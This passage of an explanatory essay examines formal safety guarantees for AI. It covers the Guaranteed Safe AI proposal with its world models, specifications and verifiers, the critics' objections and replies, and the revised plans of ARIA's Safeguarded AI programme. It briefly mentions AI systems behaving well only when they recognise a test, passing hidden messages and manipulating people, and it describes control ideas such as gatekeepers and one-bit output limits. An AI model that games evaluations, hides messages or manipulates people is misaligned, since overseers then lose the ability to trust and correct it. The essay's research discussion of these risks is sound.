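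If the shuttle's controller makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, 1,000 steps take 50 seconds. After 10,000 steps, or a little over eight minutes, the addition reaches 1 and the bound is uninformative. To keep the addition below one in a million over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be below one in a billion. Even if an engineer could detect every departure from the model, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion steps without one.

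*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a closely related formula. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is safe in the model has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality after n steps. With the same numbers, this lower bound is 90.5 per cent.

These bounds can be much too pessimistic, since a controller that keeps measuring its surroundings often corrects a small error before it matters. Total variation can also be large when a physical model is only slightly wrong. If a model predicts a stop of exactly 10 m and the shuttle always takes 10.01 m, the total variation is 1, its maximum, although the error is only a centimetre.

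### Proving safety for a whole set of models

Designers can avoid the accumulating term by proving the guarantee for every model in a set. The guarantee then holds for any number of steps, provided that reality behaves like some member of the set at every step and the proof allows that member to change from step to step. The shuttle's widened model, which allows any average deceleration down to about 4.39 m/s², works this way.

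This approach makes the shuttle more cautious, because the controller has to behave as if the worst member of the set were true. On ice, the brakes might slow the shuttle at only 1 m/s². A set that included ice would limit the shuttle to 4.8 m/s on a route with 11.5 m of clear road, even on a dry day. If the set also included the possibility of a pedestrian stepping out anywhere at any moment, the shuttle could never move.

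A larger set reduces the doubt about whether reality lies inside it, but some doubt always remains, and the bound x + y − xy still applies. The designers therefore have to decide how much speed to give up for each reduction in x.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use such proofs to control powerful AI systems. They argue that testing cannot rule out rare or hidden failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. An AI system might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

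The proposal has three parts. A *world model* is an environment model, either written by hand or learned by a machine, that describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or a bound on the probability of harm in that model.

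They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
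| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The verifier limits the first term of the identity, the chance of harm if everything else is right. Suppose people are 99 per cent confident in the world model, 99 per cent confident in the specification if the world model is right, and 99.9 per cent confident in the verifier. The chance that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999, or 97.9 per cent. Even if the verifier proves that harm is impossible, the chance of harm could still be as high as 2.1 per cent. A perfect verifier would lower that maximum only to 2.0 per cent.

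Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the problem and want the world model to include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person. They also argue that an AI system can carry out a dangerous plan reliably only if accurate predictions are possible, in which case people can build an accurate enough world model too. However, the AI system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the world model has to cover every plan the system might try. People would also need to build and check the model before the dangerous system existed.

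### The critics and the reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong. He also criticises a related proposal for machines that synthesise DNA, which he understood as requiring a proof that each sequence is safe for people. He points out that biologists do not know what much of human genetic material does.

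Nora Ammann, one of the 2024 paper's authors, replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that a guarantee concerns a model, but says the model can be true without being precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. She suggests that one could show a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins would let it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. She accepts that this check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

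Ammann also answers the objection that guarantees will cover only short periods. An AI system could run for a limited time and then shut down unless the verifier approved it again. Or the verifier could check only that a simpler backup controller would still be able to recover over the next few steps. Both ideas limit how far errors can add up by keeping the number of steps small. But each newly approved period adds its own risk, so the total still grows over a year of operation.

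In a comment below the reply, a critic who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful, sound models are feasible "risible" and the whole proposal "vaporware". He complained that supporters cite well-understood, closed systems to argue that the proposal is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. He also thought monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

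The objection to monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only under a condition and a monitor helps when that condition fails. The complaint about scope is much stronger. Ammann herself says the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet she also presents it as a way to contain AI systems that might manipulate people. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology.

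Ammann proposes limiting hidden messages by proving that a solution is the only correct one. The AI system can then either give that solution or refuse, so it can pass on at most one bit of information. The commenter asked how much economically valuable work has a single provable answer. One reply sketched a limit on how many bits a person could safely receive, but didn't estimate how much work has such an answer.

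Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, answered the DNA example with a narrower proposal. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This moves the problem, as Hatfield-Dodds says, but to a list that people can check more easily. The proof passes on as much confidence as the list deserves, and the board can keep the list short. A short list is not an option when an AI system has to give open-ended advice, and critics are right to doubt that anyone can write a specification for such advice.

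Omohundro also argued that a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find its weaknesses. Even if he is right, a proof helps only against attacks that its model includes.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas in the debate is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks each proposed action.

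ARIA has since revised its plans for two reasons, which Ammann gives in *Safeguarded AI*, the new plan she published as programme director in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million set aside for training AI models into software tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is now its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

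The programme runs until the end of 2027. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some for applications. ARIA opened a funding round on 4 September, with a cut-off of 31 October, and expected to support only a few projects.

In giving these two reasons, Ammann does not concede that good world models are impossible, and the plan still includes physical systems such as power grids. But the critics had the least to object to in cybersecurity. Engineers can specify much of a program's environment exactly, so there can be less doubt about a proof's assumptions than for a vehicle or a virus. Some doubt remains, since the verified server software still had 16 bugs.

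Ammann expects AI to make proofs much faster to produce, which will leave people to examine the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If these tools work, they could reduce x, which faster proofs alone cannot do.
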